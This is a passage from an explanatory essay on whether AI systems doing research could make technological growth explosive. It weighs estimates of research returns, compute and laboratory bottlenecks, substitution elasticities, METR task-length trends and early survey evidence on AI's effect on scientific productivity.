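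The number of human researchers an AI system is equivalent to also depends on the task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million years of work for one person, or 15 years for all the world's roughly 10 million researchers. But AlphaFold did not advance technology as a whole by 15 years, because it did almost no research of any other kind.

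The usual measure of effort, R&D spending divided by graduate pay, would err in the opposite direction. If a company replaced a $200,000 researcher with $2,000 of computing that did the same work, measured effort for that work would fall by 99 per cent. An economist using this measure would find a sharp rise in research productivity and might conclude that ideas had become easier to find.

### Would AI copies duplicate more work?

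Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they may tend to think of the same ideas. In the earlier example of a search for lost keys, all ten copies might start with the same drawer. But one company can give each copy a different part of the flat and immediately share its results with the others, whereas human researchers often compete for credit and keep unfinished work to themselves. AI companies would still compete with each other, so better coordination within each company would remove only some of the duplication.

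Research by people who use AI gives some indirect evidence of narrowing. According to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a study of 41 million scientific papers found that the use of AI tools was associated with a nearly 5 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between researchers. But these scientists chose their own projects, and may have favoured fields with plenty of data because AI works best there. A company directing a million AI researchers could assign them to a wider range of topics.

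MacAskill and Moorhouse expect λ to be closer to 1 for AI. They cite Ekerdt and Wu's argument that about half of the apparent crowding among people comes from hiring less able researchers as research expands. Copies of an AI all have the same ability, so this half would disappear, and λ would rise from 0.75 to about 0.88. A tenfold increase in effort would then produce 7.5 times as many ideas instead of 5.6 times. However, λ = 0.75 is an assumption, so the size of this correction is very uncertain.

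A change in λ affects r more when we switch from people to AI than when we reinterpret the historical data. If we choose a lower λ for the past, β has to fall too, and r hardly moves. But if β describes how hard the remaining ideas are, it should stay the same when AI replaces human researchers, even if λ changes. Suppose human research had a λ of 0.2 and a β of 1, and AI copies avoided crowding completely, which would raise λ to 1. Then r would rise from 0.2 to 1, well above the 0.6 needed for automated research alone to make growth explosive. If λ was low because experiments take time, r would not rise like this, since AI would face the same delays.

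People also need ever longer training to reach the research frontier, whereas a company can train an AI model once and run as many copies as its chips allow. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) suggests that AI's ability to combine knowledge from many fields may help it overcome human limits on creativity. Both differences would make β lower for AI than for people, but probably not by much. Longer training and larger teams explained only a small part of the historical decline in research productivity, and the easiest discoveries are already gone for AI too.

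### Beyond the range of past experience

US research effort doubled between four and five times in about 70 years, whereas the projection for AI involves 23 doublings in ten years. Many other curves would fit the historical range about as well as the standard equation.

The logarithmic equation does not fit even that range. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's units, it implies zero growth when research effort is 3.8 times lower than at the start. At past growth rates, effort was that low about 30 years before the start, when technology was clearly improving. Replacing ln(R) with ln(1 + R) avoids this problem but still makes very large increases in effort much less useful. With β = 2.4, this version gives about 50 years of progress in the decade. We therefore can't determine from the historical record whether a 10 million-fold increase in effort would bring 50 or 280 years of progress.

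The speed of change is also outside past experience. In the original projection, TFP eventually grows by about 65 per cent a year. TFP rises only when firms put ideas to use, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found that US government research took 8 to 15 years to clearly raise productivity. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that there could be a lag of a few years but argue that it would only delay the acceleration. That is true if the lag is fixed, but if firms could absorb only a certain number of new technologies each year, unused ideas would accumulate.

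### Experiments and computing power

AI adds thinking, but research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments. Whether enough thinking can make up for a shortage of these other inputs depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between thinking and those inputs. It can if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7, roughly labour's share of R&D spending, and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. They assume σ is exactly 1. If thinking grows 10 million-fold and physical inputs do not grow, TFP still rises about eightfold in a decade, which is 170 years of progress. With the same weights but a σ of 0.5, total research effort can never rise more than 3.3-fold (1/0.3), so TFP rises by at most 26 per cent, or less than 20 years of progress.

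They reply that AI could replace many experiments with simulations, design the remaining ones better and make much more use of existing data. High returns would also encourage people to build more laboratories and eventually run them with robots. These are good reasons to expect physical inputs to grow and σ to be higher than a simple count of laboratories suggests. But these reasons do not establish a value for σ, and the projection depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1.

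Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ for AI research, where the main physical input is computing power for experiments. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but include only 27 yearly observations because not every company existed throughout. In their first model, σ measures how much computing power per employee changed when computing became cheaper relative to wages.

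This model gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing better experiments. But as AI models get larger, a useful experiment may also have to be larger. In the second model, research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Training runs grew faster than computing became cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The second model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

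The two estimates have opposite implications for an explosion driven by software alone:

- If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, the same condition as r > 1.
- If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only when β is negative. A fixed number of human researchers would then already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that regression's estimate of σ depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices. The first estimate could be too high because companies bought more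 computing power partly to build larger models, not only because it became cheaper. The headcounts also include staff who did no research.

Even if the second model is right, AI might ease the shortage. Researchers already test ideas on small models and use the results to predict how those ideas will work on large ones. If AI systems became much better at these predictions, the same chips could support many more useful experiments.

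### Bottlenecks in other fields

Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to any field of research. He divides research into tasks, some done by people and some by machines. How much progress speeds up when AI improves depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and σ.

For example, suppose a laboratory spends $2 million a year on researchers and $1 million on machines and materials, close to the average split in rich countries, and σ is 0.5. Suppose all the machine tasks then become unlimited and almost free, while people keep doing the same tasks.

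1. The researchers no longer have to wait for machine tasks. With the same staff, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast.
2. The laboratory spends the $1 million it has saved on 50 per cent more researchers, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.
3. Together, these changes make progress 2.25 times as fast.

If AI does only half of the machine tasks, because the rest involve equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress is 1.44 times as fast. Jones also holds wages constant, which is reasonable for one laboratory. But the second step would fail if every laboratory tried it at once, since there are not 50 per cent more researchers to hire. For the whole economy, the initial gain in the example would be closer to 1.5.

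Taking over more human tasks has a much larger effect. If AI with unlimited productivity also did 25 per cent of the work people now do, progress in the laboratory would be four times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would be 225 times as fast. However intelligent AI is, it cannot make progress ten times as fast until it takes over about half of the human tasks. If it took over 80 per cent, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that speed.

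The σ of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who found a σ below 1 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a typical value of about 0.5. But they estimated it from differences between people working together, so it may not describe how people and AI would combine. Jones also points out that, in a large statistical analysis, his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy a million times better. Most past improvements in research tools have similarly sped up some tasks without a matching gain in understanding.

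MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields would not hold back overall progress, because overall progress is an average across fields. They write that a century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Jones argues the opposite, that the fields that improve most slowly have the greatest influence on overall productivity because people need the products of many fields. History mostly supports Jones. For example, when farming became much more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food, and further improvements in farming mattered less. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that a rapidly improving sector can shrink in this way.

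### Two conditions for AI research

Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of research effort with two, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. He shows that with a fixed number of chips and people, AI progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

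If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks while people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks and nothing increases the total supply of AI labour. The two conditions are:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

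Research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, and efficiency grew about 2.5-fold. This implies efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. These returns are essentially the r for software, measured by the cost of running AI where possible.

Nobody observes the share of research tasks that AI can do, so Tadepalli infers it from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and estimates that each doubling lets AI do 60 per cent of the remaining tasks. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share of tasks by about two-thirds every year. With a σ of 0.61, that share would have to shrink by only 28 per cent a year, so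 the capability returns are about 3.5.

This second estimate is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on how working time is spread across tasks of different lengths, which Tadepalli infers from 96 of METR's test tasks. METR chose those tasks to measure AI, and they may include too few of the long, vague projects that make up much of research. If long projects are more common in practice, each doubling automates less of the remaining work.

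When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The return to efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of cases, and uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so a shortage of it, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

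### How each difference would change r

The next table starts from MacAskill and Moorhouse's r of 0.31 and changes one thing at a time. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size, which is only illustrative.

| How AI research might differ | The historical r is | r for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copies coordinate perfectly (λ = 1) | too low | 0.42 |
| Copies duplicate more work than people do (λ = 0.5) | too high | 0.21 |
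| Average human ability has halved since the 1930s, while copies are all equally able | too low | 0.41 |
| AI needs neither longer training nor larger teams | too low | 0.44 |
| Laboratories do not grow, σ = 1 | too high | 0.22 |
| Laboratories do not grow, σ below 1 | too high | falls towards 0 |
| People still have to do some tasks, σ below 1 | too high | falls towards 0 unless AI keeps taking over tasks |
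| Extra effort becomes much less useful at very high levels | too high | falls towards 0 |
| AI differs from people in speed, quality and range of skills | wrong in an unknown direction | unknown |

Each difference that favours AI raises r by about a third. Bottlenecks can reduce r almost to zero, but only while they last. The historical r is therefore most likely to be too high in the early years of automation, when AI does much of the thinking and people still run the experiments. It could be too low later, if robots and new laboratories remove the bottlenecks.

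### Has AI changed research output yet?

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average and that they spent most of that time on more research. Pethokoukis (2026) probably draws on this study in *AI's Early Impact on Science Productivity*, an American Enterprise Institute article about whether AI could reverse the long decline in research productivity.

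If a scientist works 45 hours a week, saving 7 hours is equivalent to having 18 per cent more research time. With λ = 0.75, the flow of ideas would rise by about 13 per cent if every researcher gained as much. This would be a worthwhile one-off gain, equal to about four years of normal growth in research effort. The estimate may be too high, because the scientists estimated their own savings and many of the study's authors work for Google.

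The same survey shows bottlenecks forming, with scientists reporting a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking what AI produces. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less in the laboratory. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the scientific messages the average scientist in their sample sent to ChatGPT. In their survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast by people who had chosen to use it.

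Counts of papers show larger effects but are harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) is an early version of the study of 41 million papers. According to Persuasion, scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. These gaps may arise because ambitious scientists with large teams adopted AI first. In a separate study of two million preprints, language model use was associated with 36 to 60 per cent more manuscripts. Among AI-assisted manuscripts, more complex writing was associated with a lower chance of publication, the reverse of the usual pattern. Some of the extra papers may therefore be weak research in polished prose.

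AlphaFold offers better evidence that AI can change what researchers discover. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* describes work by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who followed research on proteins from 2017 to 2024 and found that scientists did more research on previously unstudied proteins after AlphaFold2 was released. This change comes early in drug development, however, and Benjamin Jones considers AlphaFold an example of a huge improvement in one task that does little by itself to speed up drug design. None of these studies measures whether AI has raised TFP growth, or how much an extra unit of AI research effort adds to it, so they cannot yet provide an estimate of r for AI researchers.
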